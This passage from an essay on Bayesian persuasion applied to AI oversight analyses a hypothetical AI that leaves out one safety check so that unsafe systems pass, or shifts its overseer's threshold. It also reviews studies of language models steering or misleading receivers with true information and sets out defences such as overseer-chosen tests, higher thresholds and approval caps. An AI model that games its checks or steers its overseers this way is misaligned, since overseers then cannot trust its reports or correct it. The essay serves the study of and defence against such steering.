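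But an incomplete report doesn't prove that the AI has a conflicting stake. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human may sometimes have to take an action that hides information from her. One reason is that the action can reveal something more important that only the assistant knows. They also prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies for the human and the assistant without such interference, if interference is judged over the assistant's whole policy instead of one action at a time.

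The AI must also have some control over the rule. Deciding when to stop collecting evidence can be enough, even if the AI doesn't design the tests, as in Brocas and Carrillo's example of a committee chair. But a restricted choice can protect the overseer. If the AI had to choose between the full set of checks and one with three missing, it would choose the full set. The incomplete set would let 30 unsafe systems through, so only 57% of the systems that passed would be safe, and she would run none of them.

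Finally, the AI must know roughly what will persuade the overseer, which depends on both her prior and her threshold. If her prior is 0.39 instead of 0.4, a pass with one check missing raises her belief to only 0.793, which is below her threshold, so she shuts down every system. Like the apple seller in the second section, the AI has to leave a margin for error. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) gives a general method for adding such a margin while keeping the rule close to optimal for the sender. Here, the AI could run the sixth check on a random tenth of the systems. A pass would then persuade even an overseer with a prior of 0.39, and if 40% of systems are safe, 49 in 100 would run instead of 50.

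The model also holds the overseer's values fixed, but an AI that talks with her might change them. If it persuaded her that unsafe systems are less harmful than she thought, and her threshold fell from 0.8 to 0.7, it could get 57% of systems running instead of 50%. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, argues that human goals are unsettled and open to influence, which makes it very hard to draw a principled line between giving someone good advice and manipulating her.

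*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) calls for more game-theoretic models of AI testing, but warns that omissions like this can mislead practitioners who take a model at face value. It recommends using such models to examine safety cases, which here are arguments that a system is safe because of its test results. A developer might argue that a system is safe because it passed a test that nobody could alter once results started coming in. Because of the missing check, an overseer has good reason to ask who chose the test and which other tests they could have chosen.

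## Can language models design and use such reporting rules?

The AI in the safety example can roughly predict what will persuade its overseer, calculates how many checks it can drop, and drops one. Researchers have learned a good deal about whether language models can do this kind of thing when asked, but very little about whether they would do it without being asked.

Researchers first applied Bayesian persuasion to language models as a way to improve them. *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a small model to guide a larger one with fixed weights. For each mathematics or programming problem, another model prepared seven pieces of information, each stressing a different aspect. The small model learned which signals about them led the larger model to better answers. With GPT-2, a model from 2019, as the small model, the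 larger models improved by an average of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in code.

Training rewarded the adviser for good answers, so it had no reason to withhold information. The experiment tests whether a weak model can give useful hints, but it provides little evidence about whether a sender can steer a receiver. In most later experiments, the sender has its own goal.

### Solving the game when someone sets it out

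In the standard model, the sender has two advantages: it controls the information and it sets the terms. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Information Bargaining*, used language models to separate the two. The prompts explained the game and told each model to be rational and self-interested. The researchers screened five models on the 62 of 87 game versions that had known solutions. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, passed. Their answers correlated with the theory at 0.89 and 0.85, while the other three models' correlations were between 0.28 and 0.49.

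The stakes resemble those between a school and an employer when one student in three is strong. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one. Full disclosure gives each side 1/3, while the school's best rule gives the school 2/3 and the employer nothing. In repeated games where one side always proposed the terms, o3 got 0.66 as the proposer, close to the maximum of 2/3. When the two sides took turns proposing, the final proposer got 0.49 on average, about halfway between 1/3 and 2/3. Much of the sender's gain therefore comes from its right to propose. An AI has the same right if it drafts the test plan and its overseer can only accept or refuse it.

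The sender in these games was committed, since the game carried out whatever the two sides agreed. But the models acted as equilibrium solvers, so they didn't have to notice for themselves that a partly revealing rule might benefit the sender.

### Persuasion in ordinary language

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned the theory into a test whose messages need no numbers. They took claims from four collections of human arguments. The receiver, itself a language model, rated its stance on a claim from 1 (strong opposition) to 7 (strong support), then rated it again after the sender argued for the claim. The sender's payoff was the final rating, whether or not the claim was true, so its gain from arguing was the change in rating.

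Llama-3.1-8B was the receiver for all seven senders. Over 475 cases, the average gains were:

| Sender | After one message | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The strongest models did best, though Llama-3.3-70B hardly beat a model from the same family about a ninth its size. Cheng and You also trained a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, by rewarding it for persuading the receiver. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also became more persuasive to two receivers not used in its training, so what it learned was not specific to one receiver.

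The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. In single-message exchanges, the untrained 3B model moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

These senders were not committed to a reporting rule. The prompt told the sender the state, and the sender could then write anything, so this was cheap talk. The size of the gains also suggests that they did not come from Bayesian persuasion alone. Suppose a Bayesian receiver with an accurate prior rounds her belief to the nearest of seven evenly spaced stances. Messages cannot change her belief on average, so a sender can gain at most one point, half a point because she rounded down before the message and half a point because she rounds up afterwards. DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points from Llama-3.1-8B in three rounds and 1.48 from Mistral-7B with a single message. The most likely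 explanation is that the receivers were too trusting.

Cheng and You asked 45 people to assess 149 conversations, and concluded that the receiver's changes of mind were reasonable in direction and size. The receiver was a model, so the study doesn't show how far the senders would have moved a human. Cheng and You also found that the stronger models' messages varied more from round to round, which they interpret as adaptive disclosure. But a sender can vary its wording a lot without revealing anything new, so the variation is weak evidence of a reporting strategy.

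### A rule that the sender only states

A sender in a conversation could try to supply the missing commitment by announcing its rule. In He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, this was the whole method. The sender tells the receiver how often it would be honest if the news were bad, describes the case at hand, and works out why the receiver should accept. (Li and colleagues had earlier written the rule into the receiver's prompt, so that the receiver did not have to learn it from the sender.)

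Suppose the used-car dealer from earlier, who has 30 good cars in 100, tells each buyer, "When a car is bad, I admit it four times in seven. This one is good." If something forced her to follow that rule, she would sell 60 cars, as before. But if she is free to say anything, she can make the same speech about all 100 cars, and buyers who believe her will end up with 70 bad ones. Buyers who realize this will ignore the speech. Her statement of the rule is itself cheap talk, because a buyer can't check it in a single conversation.

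He and colleagues tested eight senders against five receivers in 100 scenarios where the payoffs would lead an uninformed receiver to refuse by a narrow margin. When senders were told the payoffs, those that used Bayesian persuasion with explicit calculations succeeded 82% of the time, and those that expressed the same reasoning in plain words succeeded 77% of the time. Ordinary persuasion succeeded 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the prompt. When senders had to infer the payoffs, the plain-language version did best, at 92%, but ordinary persuasion reached about 80%.

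The stated rule contributed little to this success. When He and colleagues deleted it from DeepSeek-V3.1's messages, the success rate fell only from 98% to 95% for messages with calculations and from 83% to 78% for messages in plain words. Deleting the posterior and the expected payoff from the messages with calculations lowered the rate more, from 98% to 88%.

A sender that really was bound could also achieve a 98% success rate, because these receivers started just below their threshold, where the commitment payoff is close to 1. Telling a bound sender from an unbound one requires comparing what the sender says when the news is good with what it says when the news is bad, and a count of acceptances doesn't record that. He and colleagues themselves call the method a "one-turn rhetorical tactic".

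Careful reasoning did not protect the receivers. Those instructed to update by Bayes's rule and compare expected payoffs accepted 89% of the time, and 97% when the prompt also told them to be very rational. A receiver that takes the reporting rule on trust and calculates correctly will make whatever choice the rule implies.

Twenty-five volunteers with backgrounds in AI research also preferred the two versions of the method to ordinary persuasion, by 398 choices to 227, in pairwise comparisons of five qualities such as credibility and logic. Several said they had not checked the sums closely, but that the sums made the message look reasonable. The volunteers only rated the messages and made no decisions based on them.

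### Wording that moves the prior

In the standard model, a report's effect depends on how often it occurs in each state, not on its wording, so it makes no difference whether the prosecutor calls his report "g" or "damning". *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a stage in which wording matters. The sender first chooses a framing, such as a slogan or a style of argument, which shifts the receiver's prior even though it is the same in every state and so carries no information about the state. The receiver then applies Bayes's rule correctly to the shifted prior.

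Dütting and colleagues show with a version of the courtroom example how small the shift can be. Suppose 33 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's rule recommends conviction for all of them and for half of the innocent. Just under half of the people he recommends convicting are guilty, so the judge acquits everyone. If his manner of speaking raises her prior from 0.33 to 1/3, her posterior reaches exactly one half, and she convicts about 66 people. (The paper's text swaps the roles of the guilty and the innocent, but its numbers fit this version.)

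A prosecutor who can choose both the wording and the rule gains more than one who can choose only the rule. Suppose that in the original example, where 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, his wording raises the judge's prior to 0.4. He can now implicate two thirds of the innocent instead of three sevenths. She convicts about 77 people instead of 60 and is right 53% of the time, compared with 70% if she had heard nothing. A Bayesian is no longer guaranteed to expect no loss from listening, because her prior is now wrong.

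Finding the best wording for a fixed rule is computationally hard, and a tiny error in estimating the wording's effect can leave the sender with nothing, as in the step from 0.33 to 1/3. When the sender can also redesign the rule, its best payoff changes smoothly with the receiver's prior. The sender then needs only a rough estimate of the wording's effect, which a language model can supply.

In their case study, an invented outdoor clothing brand wants to attract fashion-conscious buyers. The slogan and product description are the framing, and the discounts are the reports, since they can reveal something about a product's style and durability. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each rewrote the text repeatedly, GPT-5.2 estimated what buyers would believe after reading each version, and optimisation software computed the best discount rule for those beliefs. Both models improved on the starting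 text, which came from the real company Patagonia.

GPT-5.2's estimate for the starting text was close to the beliefs that Dütting and colleagues inferred from the answers of 55 people. The researchers did not show people the improved texts or observe any purchases. The software computed the reporting rule, so the language models did not design it.

### Learning the rule, and practising on the receiver

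People who use an AI system usually learn from experience how much to trust its reports, which makes things difficult for a sender who tries to bring their belief exactly to the threshold for acting. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes*, a study that uses simulations but no language models, the receiver counts how often each report has occurred with each state and treats the resulting frequencies as the true probabilities.

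Suppose a judge has seen 100 earlier reports of g, learned afterwards which defendants were guilty, and convicts on g only if at least 50 of them were. Under the prosecutor's usual rule, the true share of guilty defendants among g reports is one half, so her count reaches 50 only about 54% of the time, and his expected conviction rate falls from 60% to about 32%. If he aims for a posterior of 0.6 instead, g appears in only half of all cases, but her count almost always reaches 50, so his expected conviction rate is about 49%.

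The paper proves that the sender loses less when there are fewer kinds of report and when each leaves the receiver further from indifference. The improved rule in its safety example fits this pattern, since two kinds of alert provide nearly all of the value instead of four. Learning is much slower when there are many states. In one family of problems with n states, a receiver needs at least on the order of n⁴ rounds before a nearly optimal rule earns within 1/n of the commitment payoff.

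A sender can also learn about the receiver, and can practise on a language model that simulates one. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated judges from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. In the main test, a fixed script presented the evidence from each trial in three rounds, and one of six language models acted as the court. The researchers prompted the model to update its beliefs by Bayes's rule or by one of several formulas for human error, such as giving new evidence too little weight.

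The larger models followed these formulas fairly well and the smaller ones did not. All six convicted more often when the most incriminating evidence came first, even when told to follow Bayes's rule. Some of that difference is justified in the early rounds, when the two courts have seen different evidence, but order should not matter to a Bayesian who has heard all the evidence.

Cheng and colleagues then trained small models as senders. Models trained with a mixture of simulated receivers changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only with Bayesian ones, and the advantage held when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. The same simulations could help a developer test how easily its overseers might make mistakes.

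### What models do when nobody suggests a strategy

The best evidence on how recent models behave unprompted comes from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which uses Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk game. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to the receiver, who guesses the number. The receiver wants the guess to be right, while the sender wants it to be too high by a fixed amount, called the bias. In equilibrium the sender names only an interval that contains the number, and the intervals get wider as the bias grows.

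Eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3, sent nearly 40,000 messages. Given no hint about strategy, they mostly sent the true number plus the bias, such as 0.52 when the number was 0.40 and the bias was 0.12. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the exaggeration gains the sender nothing. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the messages scored 0.82 at the largest bias, while the most informative equilibrium scores 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

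When the prompt included the equilibrium's number of intervals, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. The older models almost never did. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can be strategically vague but aren't unless something prompts them to be.

This result is reassuring about cheap talk. But a sender who could commit to a reporting rule in this game would choose full disclosure, for the same reason as the lobbyist whose ideal policy closely follows the facts. So the game can't show what these models would do when a partly revealing rule would serve the sender better than full disclosure.

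Hasani Balyani and colleagues chose cheap talk because a language model gives advice after seeing the facts and can't bind itself to a policy that outsiders have verified. Fixing the weights, which Collina and colleagues treat as a commitment, isn't enough, because the receiver still has to find out what rule the weights contain. If an overseer makes an AI submit its test plan in advance and can confirm that the AI followed it, the overseer knows the rule for that plan.

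There is also evidence that models can mislead with true statements when told to. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), a sender model was instructed to mislead and had made no commitment to a reporting rule. By selecting and arranging true fragments, it led twelve of fourteen receiver models to accept the unsupported conclusion more than 65% of the time. Methods for catching lies may not help against this. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for instance, aims to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and explicitly excludes misleading but true ones.

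### The distance from the overseer's case

For the overseer's case, the relevant differences between these experiments are what bound the sender and what it stood to gain:

| Study | The language model's task as sender | Was it bound to a rule? | What its reward or assigned goal depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Send hints to a larger model | In the theory; a trained network in practice | Quality of the receiver's answer |
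| Lin and colleagues | Bargain over a rule | Yes, the game enforced it | Receiver's action |
| Cheng and You | Argue for a claim | No | Receiver's stance |
| He and colleagues | State a rule and persuade | No | Receiver's acceptance |
| Dütting and colleagues | Write the framing | Software chose the rule, which the model assumes is binding | Predicted purchases |
| Cheng and colleagues | Present trial evidence | No | Change in receiver's belief |
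| Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Describe a number | No | Receiver's guess |
| Hu and colleagues | Arrange true fragments | No | Receiver's acceptance |

All eight studies gave the sender a reward or goal that depended on how the receiver responded. Bai and colleagues, Cheng and You, and Cheng and colleagues trained senders directly on that response, and He and colleagues trained small models on examples of successful persuasion. Only Lin and colleagues combined a conflict of interest with a rule that the model chose and had to keep, and their prompts described the whole game. None of the eight studies shows a model choosing a partly revealing rule, and being held to it, without a prompt that pointed it towards persuasion.

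Lack of ability probably won't stop language models from designing and using such reporting rules. Two reasoning models from 2025 could already solve small versions of the problem, and training on the receiver's response made even a 3B model more persuasive. It is harder to judge whether models would be inclined to use these rules, because no model in these studies had the opportunity that the AI in the safety example has.

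Such a test would be fairly simple. A researcher could ask a model to choose the checks for a batch of software before seeing any results, mention in passing that the model benefits when systems are approved, and say nothing about persuasion. Because a model might drop a check merely to save effort, the researcher would also need to give the task to copies with no stake in approval, or with a stake in rejection. If the copies that benefit from approval dropped the sixth check more often than the others, the stake would probably be why.

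## What can the receiver do to limit the steering?

Once the judge has seen report g from the prosecutor's optimal rule, she can do little about the steering except look for more evidence. Her other defences must be in place before the prosecutor chooses his rule, because they work by changing which rule is best for him. An overseer is in the same position with an AI.

### Choosing the rule herself

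In the safety example, the overseer gains 1 from running a safe system and loses 4 from running an unsafe one. The AI's rule, which leaves out one of the six checks, gives her a net gain of 0 per 100 systems. If she orders all six checks herself, she runs only the 40 safe systems and gains 40. The AI then can't steer her by choosing the checks. She could also leave that choice to someone with no stake in her decision.

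The whole gain comes from the sixth check, so an overseer who knows of only five gains nothing from the right to choose. If she knows of the sixth, she needs it only for the 50 systems that pass the other five, where it is worth up to 0.8 per system.

The overseer therefore has to know which tests are possible, and the AI may know more about this than she does. Under Kamenica and Gentzkow's broad definition, the state is the result of the best investigation open to the sender, so what counts as full disclosure depends on the sender's abilities. If the AI discovers a seventh flaw and a way to check for it, the overseer's six checks no longer amount to full disclosure. She could tell the AI to run the most informative tests it can, but only the AI would know whether it had obeyed, so the choice of tests would again be the AI's.

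If the receiver can't list the tests, she may be able to get more information by offering the sender a contract. In *Bayesian Persuasion Followed by Receiver's Mechanism Design*, Yamashita and Zhu (2022) let her make this offer after the public report, with terms that lead him to reveal more of what he knows. When the sender privately learns everything, the public report is less informative than in ordinary Bayesian persuasion, but both sides do better.

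In an invented version of the safety example, a less informative report can be good enough. Suppose the AI knows which systems are unsafe, and the overseer offers to pay it 1 for each one it admits to. The AI would gain the same amount if the system ran, so it has no reason to lie, and each admission spares her a loss of 4. She will make this offer as long as at least half of the systems that pass are safe, so the AI can leave out four checks and pass 80 systems. It admits that 40 of them are unsafe, and she runs the other 40. No unsafe system runs, but her payments use up all her gain. The AI also earns as much from an unsafe system as from a safe one, so it has no reason to build safe ones.

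### Committing to a higher threshold

The judge could instead announce that she will convict only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. By the p/t formula, convictions fall from 60 to 33.3 per 100 defendants. All 30 guilty defendants are still convicted, so her verdicts are correct 96.7% of the time instead of 70%.

This judge still minds both mistakes equally, so she keeps the benefit of the stronger evidence, whereas the earlier judge gained nothing at a threshold of 0.9 because she minded wrongful convictions more. In the limit, she refuses to convict if she has any doubt, and the prosecutor has to disclose everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow note in a footnote that if both sides can commit and one of the receiver's actions is worst for the sender, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, because the receiver can threaten to take that action whenever she is left uncertain.

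But the judge will be tempted to relent. Suppose the prosecutor ignores her announcement and runs an investigation in which report g leaves her with a 0.6 probability that the defendant is guilty. Convicting would be right 60% of the time, while keeping her word and acquitting would be right only 40% of the time. The investigation is over, so sticking to her threshold can no longer improve it. A prosecutor who expects her to relent will aim for a probability of 0.5, just as before. The judge therefore needs something to hold her to the announcement, such as a law or a reputation she needs for later cases.

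Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, study one way of doing this. A regulator has to decide whether to keep a tax break, and lobbyists commission a report to persuade her to keep it. The numbers are the same as in the courtroom example. Before meeting the lobbyists, she publicly promises to scrap the tax break, knowing that if she breaks the promise she will pay a political cost of k. This raises her threshold from 0.5 to (1 + k)/2. In courtroom terms, the judge pays a penalty of k for each conviction:

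| Threshold | Penalty per conviction (k) | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Total penalties | Correct verdicts minus penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 40 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 33.3 | 96.7 | 26.7 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The penalties always exactly cancel what the judge gains from better evidence. When she convicts, the prosecutor's evidence still leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so she does no better than if she acquitted everyone. The public still benefits from her better decisions. Tsakas and colleagues find that if keeping her promise also brings her a reward, however small, she gains by the amount of that reward.

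The penalty is so burdensome because it applies to every conviction, however strong the evidence. If it applied only to convictions below 0.9, the prosecutor would bring evidence that reached 0.9, and she would never incur it. But someone else would then have to be able to judge how strong the evidence was.

A high threshold can also go wrong when good evidence doesn't exist. Suppose the best possible test implicates every guilty defendant and one innocent defendant in ten. Of the 37 people it implicates, 30 are guilty, so the judge's posterior can't rise above 0.81. If she has committed to a threshold of 0.9, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a threshold of 0.81, the prosecutor would have to run the best test without weakening it, and the judge would be right 93% of the time. So she, too, needs to know about the possible tests, but only how convincing the best one can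 be.

In the safety example, a tiny increase in the threshold might be enough. If the AI must include or omit each check entirely, leaving one out gives a posterior of exactly 0.8, so a threshold of 0.81 forces it to include all six, and the overseer gains 40. But if the AI can run the sixth check on a random few systems, it can pass about 49 systems at that threshold, and the overseer gains only about 2.5. Human senders may respond less than the AI does here, as they did in the experiment by Fréchette and colleagues.

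### Being hard to predict

A sender can target a receiver's threshold exactly only if he knows it. Suppose the prosecutor doesn't know the judge's threshold, and let F(m) be the probability that it is m or lower. If a report brings her posterior to m, she convicts with probability F(m). F replaces the step function S from the second section, and the same rules about its shape apply.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, F(m) = m is a straight line, so every rule gets him a conviction rate of 30% and he gains nothing by steering. If high thresholds are more likely than low ones, F is convex and full disclosure is best for him. With F(m) = m², for example, he gets 30% from full disclosure and only 9% from silence. If low thresholds are more likely, F is concave and silence is best for him. With F(m) = √m, it gets him about 55%.

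So unpredictability alone isn't enough, and it can make the receiver's decisions worse. A judge who really picks her threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 gives the prosecutor no reason to inform her. If he stays silent, she convicts 30% of defendants at random and is right only 58% of the time, which is worse than acquitting everyone.

She does better if the uncertainty never lowers her threshold below its true value of 0.5. Tsakas and colleagues achieve this by making the regulator's penalty random. She asks for legal advice, which half of the time will impose a penalty of 1 on her for keeping the tax break. A report that only just persuades her when there is no penalty would save the tax break in half of 60 cases, or 30. Full disclosure would also save it in 30 cases, because proof persuades her even when there is a penalty. The lobbyists are therefore indifferent between the two,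 and by assumption they choose the one she prefers, full disclosure. She then always decides correctly and incurs the penalty in 15 cases out of 100, so her payoff rises from 70 to 85.

The best distribution of penalties raises it to 92.5. Under that distribution, her threshold is 0.5 half the time and otherwise equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The lobbyists' chance of success at any posterior above 0.5 then equals the posterior, so they can't gain by offering weaker evidence.

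Receivers may also differ without anyone designing it. *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2017) analyses a receiver whose threshold reflects something only she knows, such as what the action would cost her. She isn't tempted to relent, because the threshold reflects her real preferences. In the model, the state can take any value between 0 and 1, and she acts if its expected value exceeds her threshold. As in the courtroom, a sender who cares only about her action discloses everything if higher thresholds are always more likely than lower ones, and nothing if they are always less likely.

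For many bell-shaped distributions of costs, the sender does best to reveal the exact state when it is below a cut-off and otherwise say only that it is above. Kolotilin and colleagues show that if every type of receiver becomes more reluctant to act, the cut-off rises and the receiver learns more.

An organisation could use this by not telling the AI which overseer will review its systems. Suppose some overseers require a probability of safety of 0.8 and the rest require more. If the AI omits one check, 50 systems pass, but only the lenient overseers run them. If it includes all six, 40 pass and every overseer runs them. When more than a fifth of the overseers are strict, omitting a check gets fewer than 40 systems run on average, so the AI does best to include them all. The lenient overseers then get perfect information too, and no overseer has to reject a system she would rather run.

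This stops working if the AI can find out who the reviewer is, because it can then leave out a check whenever she is lenient. Asking her wouldn't help it, because she would give whatever answer gets her the most useful report. Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a sender who tailors information to the type the receiver reports can do no better than one who gives every type the same information, but only if the receiver has two actions and her payoff is linear in the state.

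The AI can also learn from her decisions. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* gives an algorithm for receivers with two actions, which a sender who knows the receiver's preferences can use to work out what her private source, such as a review site, tells her. He tries rules that leave her with different beliefs before she consults the source, and records how often she acts in each state. As the belief he gives her rises, this frequency jumps at certain points, and each jump corresponds to one possible report from the source. He can tell from the jump's location how persuasive that report is, and from its size how often the report occurs.

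The sender's total loss from not knowing the receiver's source at the start grows roughly as the number of rounds to the power 3/4. His average loss per round therefore shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −1/4, so he needs about 16 times as many rounds to halve it. Computing the final rule can also take exponential time. Both limits protect the receiver somewhat, but an AI that submits thousands of systems for review could have enough rounds. His learning method also assumes that her source stays the same, so she can make his task harder by changing it from time to time.

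### Gathering her own evidence

The prosecutor's optimal rule leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after report g, so even weak evidence is useful to her. Suppose she has a free test that is right 60% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Report g covers 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. If she convicts only those whom her test also implicates, she judges 36 of the 60 correctly instead of 30, which raises her total from 70 to 76 out of 100.

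The same test would have been useless if the prosecutor had left her belief in the defendant's guilt at 0.75, because even a result pointing to innocence would lower it only to 0.67, and she would still convict. So evidence that leaves a receiver right at her threshold is the least useful to her and the easiest to improve on.

A prosecutor who knows about the judge's test will change his rule. If he keeps aiming for a belief in guilt of 0.5, her test cuts his convictions from 60 to 30. If he aims for 0.6, she convicts whatever her test shows, because a result pointing to innocence lowers her belief in guilt only to 0.5. He then gets 50 convictions, and she is right 80% of the time. The test helps her more when he takes it into account, even though it then never changes a verdict.

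Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, find the same pattern when the receiver must pay for evidence but can choose how much to buy. In equilibrium she never buys any, because the sender can provide whatever evidence she would have bought. Her option to buy evidence never helps the sender, and it helps her if there are two states and two actions.

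When the receiver has more actions to choose from, being able to investigate for herself can hurt her. Suppose a minister should raise spending if the economy is about to shrink and cut it if the economy is about to grow, and the two are equally likely. Her adviser agrees about the direction but wants to avoid drastic changes, which she would make if she were at least 90% sure. He therefore gives her enough information to be just under 90% sure, and she gets the direction right nearly 90% of the time. Now suppose she can easily investigate, and would do so whenever she was more than 80% sure, in the hope of justifying a drastic change. To keep her from investigating, he leaves her only 80% sure. She doesn't investigate, and gets the direction right only 80% of the time. These numbers are invented, but Matysková and Montes show that in a model with a similar conflict, the receiver becomes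 worse off as her own information becomes easier to get.

In a 2020 paper by Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, the receiver can buy only one kind of test at a fixed price. Even with two states and two actions, she may then be better off with a worse source of information. Suppose the judge's own test is right 90% of the time and costs her a fifth as much as a wrong verdict. She would use it whenever her belief in the defendant's guilt is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the prosecutor brings evidence that raises her belief to 0.7. She then never buys the test, and her verdict is right 87% of the time.

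If the cost of the test falls to a tenth of the cost of a wrong verdict, she uses it whenever her belief that the defendant is guilty is between 0.2 and 0.8. The prosecutor could avoid the test with evidence that raises her belief to 0.8, which would get him 37.5 convictions per 100 defendants. He gets slightly more, 38.3, with evidence that puts her belief at 0.2 for five sixths of the defendants and at 0.8 for the rest. At 0.2 she is just willing to test, and her test implicates some of those defendants. She is right about 88% of the time, but after subtracting the cost of the tests, her payoff is only 80 per 100 defendants, compared with 87 when the test was more expensive. She would do better to commit to testing less readily.

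Kartik and colleagues find that better outside information can also leave the receiver worse off in verifiable disclosure when the sender has to pay to disclose evidence.

An independent check helps an overseer only if it looks for something the AI left out. If she repeated the AI's five checks, the 50 systems that passed them would pass again. An auditor who finds even one of the 10 unsafe systems among those 50 saves her 4. Another way to get such evidence is to ask several senders, which the next section covers.

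### Limiting what the AI knows

If an AI might use information against its overseer, she could give it less. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study how much to withhold when she doesn't know whether the AI shares her goals. In their main model, the AI decides who gets a medical treatment and doesn't try to persuade anyone. The overseer gains 1 for each patient the treatment helps and loses 1 for each patient it harms. An aligned AI maximises her payoff, and a misaligned one minimises it. She controls how many patients the AI treats and how informative its data about them can be.

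In their example, treatment would help four patients in nine, or 40 out of 90. Suppose the designer tells the AI to treat 40 of the 90. If the data could identify exactly whom the treatment would help, an aligned AI would treat those 40 and give her a payoff of 40, but a misaligned AI could treat 40 patients whom the treatment harms and give her a payoff of −40. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8 would rather treat nobody, since the weighted payoff is −10 and treating nobody gives 0.

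She can do better by restricting the data. Suppose the data can still identify patients who are certain to benefit, but can never show that a patient's chance of benefiting is below one third. She lets the AI treat 15 patients. In the best case all 15 benefit, and in the worst case 5 benefit and 10 are harmed, for a net loss of 5. With her weights on the two cases, using the AI is worth 2.5, so she now prefers to use it.

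Fudenberg and Liang show that the best restriction on what the AI can learn is always lopsided. If a treatment is unlikely to help most people in a group, the AI should be free to learn who will clearly benefit, but the designer may need to limit what it can learn about who will be harmed. If the treatment is likely to help, the reverse is true. When the data are unrestricted, limiting the number of treatments gives up one unit of best-case gain for every unit of worst-case loss it prevents.

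They also consider an AI that reports how the data relate to the benefits of treatment. The designer then treats everyone who, according to the report, is more likely than not to benefit. Unlike in Bayesian persuasion, the report may be false, as long as it is consistent with what she already knows. She is never better off with this arrangement and may be worse off, because a misaligned AI can then influence how many patients she treats as well as which ones.

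Keeping case data from an AI does little to prevent steering through the choice of rule, since the prosecutor needs to know only the judge's prior and threshold. To make steering harder, an overseer would have to hide how she decides rather than the facts of the case. By restricting the data, she would also lose the benefit of an aligned AI's better judgement, and she would be protected only if she were right about how much the data can reveal. A capable AI might learn more from a medical image than she expected.

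Capping the number of approvals would be more useful in the safety example. If the overseer runs at most 40 of every 100 systems, the AI gains nothing by leaving out a check, since 50 would pass but only 40 would run. Even a slight concern for her interests would then lead it to include all six checks. But she has to know roughly how many systems are safe. If the AI improved and 60 in 100 were safe, a limit of 40 would keep 20 safe systems from running.

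## Do competing senders reveal the truth?

The prosecutor gets 60 convictions because nobody else investigates the 60 people whose result is g. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also commission investigations, and must also report every result. Of the 60 people, 30 are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, so the defence lawyer can win acquittals with a test that identifies just one guilty person. The judge convicts that person but acquits the other 59, because only 29 of them are guilty. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent person. That leaves 29 guilty people among 58, and the judge convicts them all. The defence lawyer can then prove another person's guilt, and so on until nobody is left in the group.

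In the formal model both lawyers choose their investigations at the same time, but the reasoning is similar. If the combined evidence leaves the judge's belief in guilt at some μ between 0 and 0.5, she acquits. The prosecutor would then gain by adding a test that moves her belief to either 0 or 0.5, since she would convict with probability 2μ. If μ is at least 0.5 but below 1, she convicts, and the defence lawyer would gain by adding a perfect test, which leads to an acquittal with probability 1 − μ. So no equilibrium leaves her in doubt. Once her belief is 0 or 1, no truthful test can change it, so neither lawyer gains by adding one. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the 70 innocent ones.

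Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, give a general test for two or more senders. A set of posteriors can arise in equilibrium if and only if, at each of them, every sender's payoff equals its concave closure, so that no sender wants to split the belief further. We can therefore check each sender separately and keep the beliefs that pass for all of them. The prosecutor doesn't want to split a belief of 0 or one of at least 0.5, and the defence lawyer doesn't want to split a belief of 1 or one below 0.5, so only 0 and 1 pass for both.

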